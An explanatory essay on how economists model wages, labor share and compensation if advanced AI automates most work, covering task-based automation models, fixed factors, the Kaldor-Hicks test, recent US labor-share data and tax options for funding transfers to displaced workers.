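# Economists on compensation if advanced AI drives wages toward zero

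## What falling wages and compensation mean

Economists who study advanced AI disagree about what would happen to wages if machines could do every job that people do. In some of their models, output rises sharply while wages collapse. Society as a whole would then be far richer, but people who live on their wages could be far poorer. They would be fully compensated only if the gains were large enough to cover their losses and someone transferred the money to them.

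Falling wages would reverse a long trend. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, attributes the rise in wages since the Industrial Revolution to the scarcity of labor. Machines and factories could multiply faster than people, so labor became the bottleneck in production and was highly paid. Living standards in the advanced economies have grown about twentyfold over that period. AI systems and robots that could do all human work would end that scarcity, because firms that needed more labor could build more of them.

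Four works are central to the debate. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh model wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), a survey, Trammell and Korinek put the main growth models into a common framework and examine what each implies for output and wages. In *A World Without Work* (2020), Daniel Susskind expects machines to leave too little well-paid work for everyone and wants the state to share out the income. In "The Turing Trap" (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson warns that AI built to imitate people would deprive workers of bargaining power, and with it their means of insisting on a share of the gains.

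### Three claims about wages

People discussing AI and pay often conflate three claims. The first is that the labor share, the fraction of total output that goes to people for their work, will fall. The second is that wages, what one unit of human work earns after adjusting for prices, will fall below today's level. The third and most drastic is that wages will approach zero.

Wages can rise even as the labor share falls, because total labor income is output multiplied by the labor share. Suppose output starts at 100 and workers receive 60. If output grows tenfold while the labor share drops from 60% to 12%, workers receive 120, and their wages double if the workforce stays the same size. For wages to fall, the share must shrink by a larger factor than output grows, which in this example means dropping below 6%.

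In the models Trammell and Korinek survey, labor's share of income goes to zero in nearly every scenario in which machines take over production, but wages may grow explosively, stagnate or fall to zero, depending on how closely machines can substitute for people and whether some other input, such as land, is scarce.

Wages could also fall below today's level without reaching zero. In the calibrated version of Korinek and Suh's model, as Trammell and Korinek describe it, wages rise, then fall, then stagnate at a low level. That would be a disaster for a household with no savings, but replacing its lost income would take less compensation than if wages fell to zero.

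### Complements and substitutes

Which claim comes true depends heavily on how capital and labor combine. Capital here means machines, robots, computing hardware and other produced assets that help make other things.

If a road crew has ten diggers and ten shovels, an eleventh shovel adds almost nothing because there is no one to use it. When production as a whole works roughly like this, extra capital makes labor relatively more valuable and raises labor's share of income. Economists then call capital and labor gross complements. If extra capital lowers labor's share instead, they are gross substitutes.

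The standard measure of how easily capital and labor can replace each other is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change their ratio of capital to labor when the relative price of the two changes by one percent. Capital and labor are gross complements if the elasticity is below one and gross substitutes if it is above one. At exactly one, their shares of income stay the same however much capital accumulates. Trammell and Korinek, relying on Sebastian Gechert and colleagues' review of the estimates, put today's elasticity at no more than one. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman have argued that capital and labor are already gross substitutes, but this is a minority view.

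At the far end lie perfect substitutes, inputs that can replace each other at a fixed rate however much of each a firm uses. Output is then just a sum,

Y = AK + BL,

where K is the quantity of capital, L the quantity of labor, and A and B are the amounts that a unit of each produces. The labor share is BL / (AK + BL). Let people contribute 60 and machines 40. If machines multiply until they contribute 540, output reaches 600 and the labor share drops from 60% to 10%. Each worker still produces and earns exactly what he or she did before. Workers have lost nothing in absolute terms, though they have also gained nothing from a sixfold expansion of the economy.

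The term "gross substitutes" can mislead because it is defined by shares of income, not by whether wages fall. Trammell and Korinek show that when capital and labor are the only inputs, and doubling both doubles output, adding capital never lowers the average wage. If the two are imperfect substitutes, adding capital raises it, since abundant machines still complement human work a little. The average wage falls only if there is another factor, such as a scarce natural resource or a technology that draws equipment away from human workers and into robots.

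### Why this differs from ordinary displacement

New technology has always destroyed some jobs. Usually, the workers who lose them suffer while others gain, and labor as a whole keeps its value. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. Newcomers whose mix of skills differs from the existing workforce's can push down pay in the occupations they are best at, but in the simple two-input economy the existing workers' total wages must rise, so some workers gain more than the others lose. In principle, a tax on the rising wages could compensate the workers whose wages fall, and displaced workers can retrain for occupations where pay is rising.

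Neither remedy works if all labor loses its value. Retraining doesn't help if machines can do the next job too, and there are no winning workers to compensate the losing ones. The money has to come from the owners of capital or of fixed factors, which are inputs such as land and minerals whose supply nobody can increase. Some of those owners may live in other countries. Korinek observes that a government can potentially compensate losers at home, but that no effective mechanism exists for compensating whole nations that technological change leaves worse off.

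Many analysts doubt that AI will affect work differently from earlier technologies. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, a 2026 article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that industrial machinery, computers and the internet all changed work without eliminating it, and that displaced workers moved into new occupations, some created by the technology itself. ITIF sees little reason, given that record, to expect AI to be different.

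Past technologies created new work for the people they displaced, but those machines could do only some human tasks. Trammell and Korinek accept that technology keeps creating new kinds of work, but they argue that people have a finite set of physical and mental capabilities, and a machine that can replicate all of them can also do any new task that people could do. The historical record doesn't show whether such machines will arrive. If they do, displaced workers will no longer be able to move into new kinds of work, except perhaps where customers specifically want a human. Korinek has suggested childcare, sports, the arts and religious services as examples.

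### Possible and paid compensation

Welfare economics, which evaluates outcomes by their effect on people's well-being, has two standards for judging a change that helps some people and hurts others. Under the stricter one, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, a change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Almost no large economic change meets that standard without compensation, because someone nearly always loses.

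In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed more permissive tests. Kaldor asked whether the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully and still come out ahead. Under Hicks's version, a change passes if the losers could not afford to bribe the winners to give it up. Economists usually treat the two versions together as the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a change can pass even if the winners never pay the losers.

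Compensation is possible if the winners could make the losers whole and still be better off. It is paid if the losers actually receive enough to be no worse off, and only then can a change with losers become a Pareto improvement. An economist who says that automation "makes society better off" may mean only that it passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires compensation to be possible but not paid, so people who lose their wages may still be worse off.

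Suppose the workforce is constant and workers own no capital or land. If output doubles from 100 to 200 while total labor income falls from 60 to 20, the owners' income rises from 40 to 180.

Restoring the workers' old income of 60 takes a transfer of 40, or 20% of the new output. The owners keep 140, more than three times their original 40, so compensation is possible. Any increase in output would have been enough, because after workers receive 60, the owners are left with more than 40 whenever output exceeds 100. This assumes that the transfer doesn't reduce output, but real taxes may.

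The old income may be too low a benchmark, because wages would probably have kept rising without AI. If they had grown by 2% a year over the 20 years that output took to double, workers' income would have reached about 89. One might also argue that workers should keep their old 60% share of output, which now comes to 120.

| Benchmark | Workers' income | Transfer needed | Transfer as share of output | Left for owners |
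|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old income | 60 | 40 | 20% | 140 |
| Old income plus 2% annual growth | 89 | 69 | 35% | 111 |
| Old share of output | 120 | 100 | 50% | 80 |

Owners come out ahead in every row, but the compensation in the last row is two and a half times that in the first. Paying workers 120 makes them twice as rich as they were, which goes well beyond making up their loss and gives them an equal proportional stake in the gains. One can think workers deserve that, but this is a view about fairness that does not follow from the Kaldor-Hicks test. Economists who disagree about whether society can "afford" to compensate workers may agree on every fact about the economy but have different rows in mind.

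Two complications apply whichever benchmark one picks. First, Korinek expects computers and robots to become relatively cheap, while energy, food and housing may become relatively expensive. A household that spends most of its budget on rent and groceries could receive its old income, adjusted by an average price index, and still be worse off. Second, work is also the main way working-age adults spend their time, as Korinek points out, and a transfer that replaces their income does not fill those hours.

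### The labor share and wages in 2026

American workers now receive an unusually small share of what the economy produces. In the second quarter of 2026, the labor share in the nonfarm business sector was 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A different measure, which compares employees' wages and benefits with all income in the economy, was 49.6% in the third quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) adds that this year is on track to be the first with that figure below half since records began in 1929. The Bureau's measure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work and the other does not, so the two figures do not show a single decline from one quarter to the next.

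Trammell and Korinek offer a way to check whether this is the beginning of the break that the models predict. Kaldor, the economist behind the compensation test, also observed that industrial economies show roughly steady growth in output per person and a roughly steady labor share. If production were fully automated, growth should accelerate and the labor share should plunge. Trammell and Korinek found no such break in their 2025 revision. Growth was not rising, and any increase in capital's share was modest and easy to explain in other ways.

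Their verdict on growth still holds. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but single quarters vary widely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts the full-year increase at 2.1%, which equals the average rate since 1947 and exceeds the 1.5% average of the 2007–2019 business cycle. Even that improvement may owe little to AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the gains so far predate it, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*.

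The labor share is harder to dismiss as evidence, since AI could be expected to lower it and it is at a record low, but the timing fits AI badly. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) cites a November speech in which Barr, a Federal Reserve official, said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, two decades before the current generation of AI. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) notes that economists still disagree about how much of that long decline reflects weaker bargaining power, earlier automation or changes in how businesses record their income.

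The most recent drop in the labor share also looks fairly mundane. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly compensation in the business sector rose 3.5% and output per hour rose 2.1%, while the prices businesses received for their output rose 4.7%. Together, these figures imply that the labor share fell by about 3% of its previous level. Productivity growth was ordinary, but pay notably failed to keep up with prices. In the models of full automation, by contrast, the share falls because machines produce a large amount of new output.

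Wages have stalled after inflation. Hourly compensation in the nonfarm business sector, adjusted for consumer prices, was 0.1% lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Average hourly earnings rose 3.0% before inflation in the year to November, and unemployment stood at 4.0%, down from 4.5%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The fall in unemployment somewhat overstates the improvement in the labor market, because the number of people with jobs barely changed while the labor force shrank by about a million. These figures don't show a collapse in the value of labor, and none of them separates the effect of AI from inflation and other influences on pay.

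They also don't rule out a collapse later. In Korinek and Suh's calibrated model, wages rise before they fall, so the labor market would be expected to look healthy beforehand. Trammell and Korinek add that if AI first automates research and development, the transformation could come with very little warning in the economic data.

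## When economic models predict that wages collapse

### A race between automation and capital

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for years and then drop abruptly. They divide all work into tasks far smaller than a job and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet takes almost none, while walking over uneven ground takes a great deal, although people do it without thinking. Machines can do every task below a threshold of complexity, which rises as computing improves, and only people can do the rest. New occupations, such as prompt engineering, only recombine the same tasks.

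Production needs all of the tasks, so a shortage in one limits the value of the others. In any task that machines can do, one unit of capital does the work of one unit of labor. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. Firms spread their capital over the automated tasks, which get K/Φ each, and keep people for the rest, which get L/(1 − Φ) each. Labor stays scarce as long as automated tasks are better supplied than human ones, that is, as long as

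K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

Suppose there are four units of capital for each unit of labor. When machines can do half of all tasks, the ratio of tasks they can do to tasks they can't is 1, and labor is scarce. When they can do 80%, that ratio rises to 4, equal to the ratio of capital to labor, and labor is no longer scarce, even though a fifth of all tasks still require a person.

Automating a task pushes wages both up and down. Plentiful capital takes over a task that was short of labor, which raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But the displaced workers move into those tasks, which lowers the value of each worker's labor there. If the capital stock is fixed, the first effect dominates early and the second later, so wages rise and then fall, sometimes suddenly. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, with ten units of capital per unit of labor and tasks that substitute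 very poorly for one another, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before that share reaches 91%.

By that point, the tasks only humans can do are too few to occupy every worker. Some people take up tasks that machines can also do, and no employer will pay them more than it costs to rent a machine. Because workers in the model are identical and can move between tasks, everyone earns this same wage. It equals the return on a unit of capital, which is now A, the economy's overall level of productivity.

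Labor is scarce when the ratio of capital to labor, K/L, exceeds Φ/(1 − Φ), where Φ is the share of tasks that are automated. New investment can keep labor scarce by raising K/L, so wages depend on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep up with automation. At full automation, Φ/(1 − Φ) is infinite, so no amount of capital can raise K/L above it, and the wage is A however much people save.

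More capital never hurts workers in this model. Wages fall because automation shifts existing capital from tasks that complement human work to tasks that people used to do.

### Four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths for automation. They take their 5-year and 20-year deadlines from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who estimated in May 2023 that machines might match people's general abilities within 5 to 20 years.

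| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They rise roughly in step with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | The remaining tasks run out in year 20 | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Full automation in 5 years | The remaining tasks run out in year 5 | They collapse after about 3 years |
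| Burst of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the burst scenario, law or custom might protect the last tasks left to humans, and wages recover once investors have built enough capital to make labor scarce again. In the two scenarios with full automation, wages never recover, even though output eventually grows by 18% a year.

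The paper's parameters are enough to calculate the wage, which the paper doesn't report. The simulations start with machines able to do 60.8% of tasks, 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor, A at 0.5 and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. Output is therefore 0.5 / (0.608²/4.6 + 0.392²), or about 2.14. Labor's share is 66%, which makes the starting wage about 1.40. After the collapse, the wage equals A, or 0.50. That drop of about 64% would be ruinous for most households, but the wage would still be well above zero.

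With the starting capital stock, labor would stop being scarce once machines could do 82% of tasks. By the same formulas, the economy starts slightly past the level of automation at which wages peak, so further automation would lower wages immediately if investors added no capital.

If the complexity of human work has no upper limit, as in the business-as-usual scenario, wages stagnate in the long run only if machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Automation in that scenario is 18 times slower. The 18% cutoff is the rate at which capital can grow. Subtracting 10% for depreciation and 4% for impatience from the 50% return on capital leaves 36%, which is then divided by 2, a parameter for how strongly households prefer steady consumption.

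Between 9% and 18%, wages grow forever but more slowly than output, so labor's share should go to zero. (In the paper's proposition it goes to one, which contradicts the proof in the appendix.) Deliberately slowing automation could therefore keep wages growing, but the loss of output would increase over time.

Fast automation alone is unlikely to produce a permanent wage collapse in this model. The collapse comes mainly from the assumption that machines will eventually be able to do all work. Korinek and Suh defend this assumption by arguing that the human brain has finite computing capacity. Trammell and Korinek add that if such machines can be built at all, however expensive, rising wages will eventually make them worth building.

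### How much the calibration can tell us

The figure of 0.50 is much less certain than the direction of change. Trammell and Korinek point out that data on today's economy don't determine the wage after full automation. While people and machines are complements, labor's weight in production and its efficiency can offset each other exactly, so very different combinations of the two fit the same data. Once machines are perfect substitutes, the two no longer offset each other, and those combinations predict different wages. With Korinek and Suh's elasticity, doubling the weight and adjusting the efficiency so that the model still fits today's data would quadruple the predicted wage from 0.50 to 2.00, which is higher than the starting wage.

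The baseline model also has no one who would need compensation, because a single representative household supplies all the labor and owns all the capital. That household gains more as an owner than it loses in wages. The model can show that wages fall, but it can't represent the harm to people who own no capital.

An extension of the model does distinguish among workers, by the most complex task each can perform. If skill has no upper limit, a shrinking elite earns ever more, while wages fall to A for everyone whose most complex task has been automated. Some workers also gain in the Anthropic Institute's 2026 report *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, in which AI slows wage growth in cognitive occupations and speeds it up in others.

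In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) proves the seemingly opposite result that total wages end up no lower than they were before advanced AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and work as before, so in competitive markets they must earn at least as much outside it. He still finds that wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and that labor's share of income goes to zero.

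The two results differ because they use different baselines. Restrepo compares the automated economy with one that has no computing power, and his model includes no other machinery. In Korinek and Suh's model, people working without capital would earn exactly A, the same as after the collapse. The AI-free zone guarantees workers what they could produce without equipment. Today's wages are higher because people work with a large stock of equipment, which its owners would have no reason to bring into the zone. Restrepo acknowledges that the guarantee can fail if AI uses up a finite resource that workers need.

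### When land or another input is scarce

Such a resource can take wages all the way to zero. The table gives Trammell and Korinek's results if technology keeps making machines, but not people, more productive. "Land" stands for any fixed factor.

| Inputs | How well machines replace people | Wages in the 2023 version | Wages in the 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and labor | Gross but imperfect substitutes | Rise ever faster | Rise ever faster |
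| Capital and labor | Perfect substitutes | Settle at a low level | Stagnate |
| Capital, labor and land | Gross but imperfect substitutes | Not listed | Rise or fall |
| Capital, labor and land | Perfect substitutes | Fall to zero | Fall to zero |

To see why land matters so much, suppose a robot costs $100,000, and savers keep buying robots until each robot earns $14,000 a year, just enough to cover wear and the return savers require. If a robot does one person's work, nobody will pay a person more than $14,000 a year to do it. If a later model costs the same but does the work of ten people, the wage drops to $1,400. If it does the work of a hundred, the wage drops to $140.

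If production didn't need land, the human wage wouldn't fall. Adding robots wouldn't reduce what each one could produce, so a robot that did ten people's work would earn ten times as much. When production needs land, each added robot reduces what the others can produce. Savers keep adding robots until the return falls back to the minimum they will accept, and the benefit of better robots goes to landowners and to buyers of robot labor. If technology improved people's work as much as the robots', the wage would level off at the $14,000 a robot earns.

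Korinek and Suh get this milder result when they add a fixed factor that receives 10% of output. In their model, one machine always does one person's work, so the wage stops falling when it reaches the return that savers require, which is 0.14 with their parameters. But the fixed factor also makes the collapse much harder to avoid. Even under business as usual, with an endless supply of human tasks, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25.

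However, wages would reach zero only if capital could substitute for labor almost perfectly. In Trammell and Korinek's formula, wages fall only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor exceeds one divided by land's share of output. They put the share of natural resources below 5%, so the elasticity would have to exceed 20. It is at most one today. Wages would rise if machines were only very good substitutes for people, though machines that could do everything people do might push the elasticity above 20.

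Robots can also lower wages without any fixed factor, by drawing investment away from the equipment workers use. In Trammell and Korinek's example, robots produce goods alone in one sector and people use equipment in another. If equipment accounts for a third of output in the human sector, workers' productivity there has to grow at least half as fast as the robots' to keep wages from falling.

Trammell and Korinek kept the main wage results when they revised their survey, but they became less willing to predict. In 2023, they thought the most likely long-run transformation was one in which AI outsmarts everyone. People would then keep positive wages only if AI made them more productive or society reserved jobs for them. In the revision, they conclude that little can be said today about whether total wages will rise or fall.

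### Automated research

Wages might recover if AI also speeds up invention. Korinek and Suh extend their model so that machines automate research as well as production. More capital then produces more ideas, which raise output and so fund more capital. With enough automation, this feedback loop drives productivity (A) toward infinity in finite time, shortly after year 10 in their simulation. Because the wage can never fall below A, wages rise too, even as labor's share of output declines.

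Whether new ideas keep wages from collapsing depends on what researchers, human or artificial, choose to improve. In Korinek and Suh's extension, a new idea raises the productivity of everything, including human work. Trammell and Korinek expect incentives to favor improving machines instead, once machines are plentiful and no longer need people. They think it would be very inefficient to steer technology toward labor permanently. Progress that only makes robots better leaves wages flat in a two-input economy and drives them to zero if land is scarce. Korinek and Suh expect fixed factors to slow both research and production eventually, but they don't model that constraint together with the gains from new ideas.

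### Jobs that people want people to do

Society might also choose to reserve some work for humans. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Their formulas imply that if 10% of tasks stayed human forever, capital would accumulate until the wage reached about 13.7, nearly ten times its starting level. If machines took over those tasks too, the wage in the same model would be 0.50.

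Such an extreme difference comes from assuming that people can't replace the reserved tasks with more of everything else. Philip Trammell tests that assumption in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the nonprofit research group Forethought. He begins with the case for optimism about labor's share of output. Suppose people have a mild taste for human services, which can give a person at most one unit of satisfaction, while machine-made goods can give at most ten. Once everyone has a warehouse full of cars, clothes and food, a concert ticket is worth more to them than a second full warehouse. As machine-made goods pile up, nearly all spending shifts to human performers, and labor's share approaches 100%.

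Trammell doubts that people will get enough of what machines make and spend the rest of their income on human services, because new kinds of goods will keep appearing. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Human services may be unique, but so is Coca-Cola's original drink, and its share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as rival sodas multiplied. Human services also take time to enjoy, so people might turn down even a free human performance if machines offered a much better way to spend the evening.

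He concludes that a preference for human work will probably slow the decline in labor's share without reversing it. This seems right, though his argument from new products is mostly by analogy, and people still pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers. We can also infer little about wages from it. In the simplest models, as Forethought's essay notes, wages rise after full automation, but they could fall to zero if human services stop being worth anyone's time.

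Restrepo is more pessimistic about the human touch. He suggests that enough computing power could substitute for it, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when a tireless team of artificial experts was available. Some work might remain human because there were already so many people to do it that automating it wasn't worth the computing power, but that work would pay poorly.

### Whether capital can keep accumulating

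In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), published in his newsletter Economic Forces, the economist Brian Albrecht questions a different premise, that capital will keep growing without limit. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, labor's share of income reaches zero only if capital does grow this way. The return on the next machine would always have to exceed the return savers require, however much capital accumulates. Savers require perhaps 3–5% a year, plus enough to cover depreciation. Rapid progress raises depreciation, since each new generation of AI hardware makes the last one obsolete. With depreciation of 30%, the return would have to stay above about 33%. If it fell below that, accumulation would stop, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

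Korinek and Suh's economy would meet this condition, since capital earns 50% after the collapse. Raising depreciation from 10% to 30% would cut long-run growth from 18% a year to 8%, but capital would still grow forever. Diminishing returns are the more serious threat. Albrecht mentions land, which is a fixed factor, and in both papers a fixed factor lowers the return on capital to the minimum that savers accept.

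Albrecht is right that unlimited accumulation is a strong assumption, but his objection gives workers little reassurance. It bears on labor's share and on how rich the owners of capital become. If machines remain imperfect substitutes, slower accumulation leaves less capital to complement human work, so wages are lower than they would otherwise be. If machines are perfect substitutes, the wage equals the return on a machine that does one person's work, and falls with it. In Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed factor, capital stops growing, as he expects, and labor keeps a positive share of output, but the wage is 0.14, compared with 0.50 if capital could grow forever.

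## Whether the gains could pay for compensation

The share of output needed to compensate workers depends on how much richer the economy has become. The economist Alex Tabarrok estimated this share in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Marginal Revolution, September 2026). He assumes that without AI, output per person would grow by 2% a year and workers would keep receiving 60% of output. He then asks what transfer would keep total labor income on that path ten years from now.

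His figures follow from a short formula. As a share of output, the transfer is

T = 0.60/R − s,

where R is output with AI divided by output without it, and s is the new labor share. The first term is the share of the larger economy that would match what workers would have earned without AI, and the second is the share they still earn. If T is negative, workers as a group come out ahead without any transfer.

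| Tabarrok's case | Annual growth | Labor share after ten years | Transfer as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can profitably replace few workers | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| AI also creates new tasks for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| AI displaces three-quarters of labor income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

The transfer is modest even in the last case, which sounds the worst for workers, because output is more than twice what it would have been without AI.

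But workers in that case still earn nearly a quarter of output. The next table applies the formula to a labor share of zero, as in most models of full automation. Its figures are calculations, not Tabarrok's own estimates.

| Years of faster growth | Transfer at 5% growth | Transfer at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% of output | 41% of output |
| 10 | 45% of output | 28% of output |
| 20 | 34% of output | 13% of output |

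Compensation is possible in every cell of the table. If output without AI would have been 100, owners would have received 40. After ten years of 5% growth and a full transfer to workers, owners keep about 74. With 10% growth, they keep about 153. But even the smaller transfer, 28% of output, would exceed all current American tax revenue, which Korinek and Lockwood (2026) put at about 25% of output in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*.

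The transfer is also largest at the start, before growth has compounded. A sudden collapse in wages would therefore be much harder to pay for than the same collapse spread over 20 years.

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, argues that governments could provide part of the compensation by shifting taxes from labor to consumption, since people who live on capital also pay consumption taxes. Federal payroll taxes alone are about 6% of output. Tabarrok calculates that at a labor share of 45%, each dollar of tax shifted saves workers a net 55 cents, because they pay the other 45 cents in consumption tax.

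As the labor share falls, workers save more on each dollar of tax shifted from wages to consumption, but there are fewer dollars to shift. At today's rates, payroll taxes take about a tenth of labor income. With a labor share of 22.9%, they would raise only about 2.3% of output, and replacing them with a consumption tax would save workers about 1.8% of output, about a third of the 5.3% transfer. Governments could also shift income taxes on wages, but revenue from those would shrink too, and at a labor share of zero there would be no wage taxes left to replace.

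### Losses hidden in the total

Total labor income can stay the same while millions of people lose much of theirs. In the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues at the Anthropic Institute, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and the labor share has fallen from 60% to 45%. Workers as a group therefore earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, so by Tabarrok's formula they need no transfer.

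But people in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, earn 31% less in total than they would have without AI. Their wages are 11.5% lower, and more than a fifth of their jobs have disappeared since mid-2026. Wages in all other occupations are 34% higher. Restoring the cognitive occupations' income would take about 9% of output, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20% better off than without AI.

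The balance between the two groups also depends on how readily investors supply more capital when its return rises. Korinek, Jones and colleagues assume that investors supply 3% more capital when the return rises by 1%, but nobody has measured this figure. If they supplied only 1% more, output would be 21% higher instead of 32%, and the labor share would be 41%. Tabarrok's formula then gives a transfer of about 8% of output just to restore total labor income. This calculation ignores how the losses are distributed among workers.

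Tabarrok thinks the 9% figure makes the problem look harder than it is, because many accountants will retire without having to become nurses, and young people will train as nurses from the start. He concedes that this would not help much by 2030, but expects it to matter over ten years. When he reran the scenarios over ten years, only the modest one required a transfer to workers as a group.

The ten-year result deserves little weight. Korinek, Jones and colleagues stopped at 2030 largely because their model leaves out rapid advances in robotics. They assume that AI cannot do the work of nurses or electricians, so people who would have become accountants can take those jobs instead. If robots could do that work, the wage gains that offset the accountants' losses might disappear.

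### The messy middle

AI might also displace many people before it creates much wealth. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls this possibility the "messy middle" and credits it to Molly Kinder. In June 2026 he raised it with two economists, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Philip Trammell.

Suppose a firm replaces an engineer who costs $200,000 a year with software that costs $190,000 to run, and the engineer's next job pays $150,000. The firm saves $10,000 and the engineer loses $50,000, so the saving cannot cover the loss. If the software cost $20,000, the firm would save $180,000, more than three times the engineer's loss. The savings would be too small to compensate a great many workers only if AI were good enough to replace them but barely cheaper than they are.

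Trammell called this possible but "a pretty narrow window". He expects that technology able to automate so many jobs would make the economy grow very fast. Patel added that AI able to replace every software engineer could probably do a lot of other office work too, which would increase the savings.

Compensation could take most of the gain from AI. Korinek, Jones and colleagues describe a case they consider plausible in which firms use AI widely but it raises productivity only moderately, capital is slow to expand, and displaced workers struggle to find new jobs. Output in 2030 is 7.2% higher than without AI, and compensating workers in cognitive occupations would take 84% of that gain. This is still possible, but not if the tax used to fund it wasted a fifth of the gain. In the extreme scenario, compensation would take a little over a third of the gain.

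Trammell also pointed out that if AI were very productive, interest rates would be high and machine-made goods would become cheap, so even small savings would buy a lot. This would not help people without savings. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay Trammell wrote with Patel, puts the share of Americans with zero or negative wealth at about 25%.

Imas worried more about slow displacement into worse jobs. Telephone companies automated their operators' work gradually, from about 1920 to 1940, and most operators found other jobs, but at lower pay. Such losses don't show up as mass unemployment, and a government would find it difficult to work out whom AI had harmed and by how much. Paying everyone instead would cost far more than the losses.

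### Taxing the workers who gain

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, calculate how heavily a government would have to tax the workers who gain from AI to compensate those who lose. In their model, as AI improves, wages fall for workers who compete with it, such as customer service agents and routine coders. Wages rise faster than output for workers who build AI and also have skills that the rest of the economy needs, such as machine learning engineers. A third group, which includes doctors and teachers, sees its wages rise in line with output and needs no compensation.

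The simplest version has only builders and replaceable workers, in equal numbers. Suppose output is 100 when firms first adopt AI, and each group earns 50. By the paper's formulas, once AI is four times as productive, output is 125, with builders earning 100 and replaceable workers 25. A 25% tax on builders, paid to replaceable workers, would bring the workers back to 50 and leave builders with 75, still more than they had before.

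That is the highest rate the government needs for this purpose. When AI is sixteen times as productive, replaceable workers earn 12.5, but builders earn 200, so a tax of about 19% is enough. Giving both groups an equal share of output would require a rate that keeps rising, from 37.5% to about 47% over the same range.

Taxing AI companies instead would raise too little at first. Jackson and Kanik also simulate an economy in which a monopoly sells AI. The monopoly's profits don't cover the replaceable workers' losses until AI is almost six times as productive as when firms began to use it. Until then, the government has to tax the builders as well.

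The tax on builders works because all output in the competitive version goes to workers, so when output rises, one group must gain more than the other loses. But Jackson and Kanik assume that AI can never do the builders' work. Even when they consider AI that helps produce more AI, it substitutes only for the workers it could already replace.

If machines could do the builders' work too, no winning workers would be left to tax. Jackson and Kanik suggest that a government could similarly tax the owners of other scarce inputs, such as computing infrastructure, energy, land and data.

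However, taxing owners can reduce output more than taxing the builders, who in this model work the same hours whatever the tax. Investors who expect a heavy tax on machines may build fewer of them, which would leave less output for compensation.

### What a government could tax

Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to shift from taxing labor to taxing consumption, and eventually capital, as automation advances. Labor taxes would be the first to stop raising enough revenue, because the labor income they tax disappears. If people work 0.5% more for each 1% increase in the share of pay they keep, their formula implies that labor taxes could raise at most 46% of output at today's labor share. If the labor share fell to 23%, the maximum would be 21%, and at 5% it would be about 5%.

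They favor taxing consumption next because a constant tax rate on spending does not discourage saving. Suppose an investor can turn $100 into $110 by waiting a year. If the government takes half of all spending, the investor can buy $50 worth of goods today or $55 worth next year, so the return on waiting is still 10%. A 50% tax on investment income would cut that return to 5%. A consumption tax also reaches existing fortunes when their owners spend them. In a version of the model without labor, a government that taxed consumption heavily enough and paid everyone the same amount could bring people's consumption as close to equal as it liked without slowing investment.

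Real governments could not go that far, because some people would evade the tax and others would make untaxed goods and services at home. If these problems limited the consumption tax, Korinek and Lockwood would accept some tax on ordinary investment returns, despite the harm to growth. They would generally avoid taxing the robots and computers that firms use in production at this stage. A tax on AI services sold to consumers, by contrast, works like any other consumption tax.

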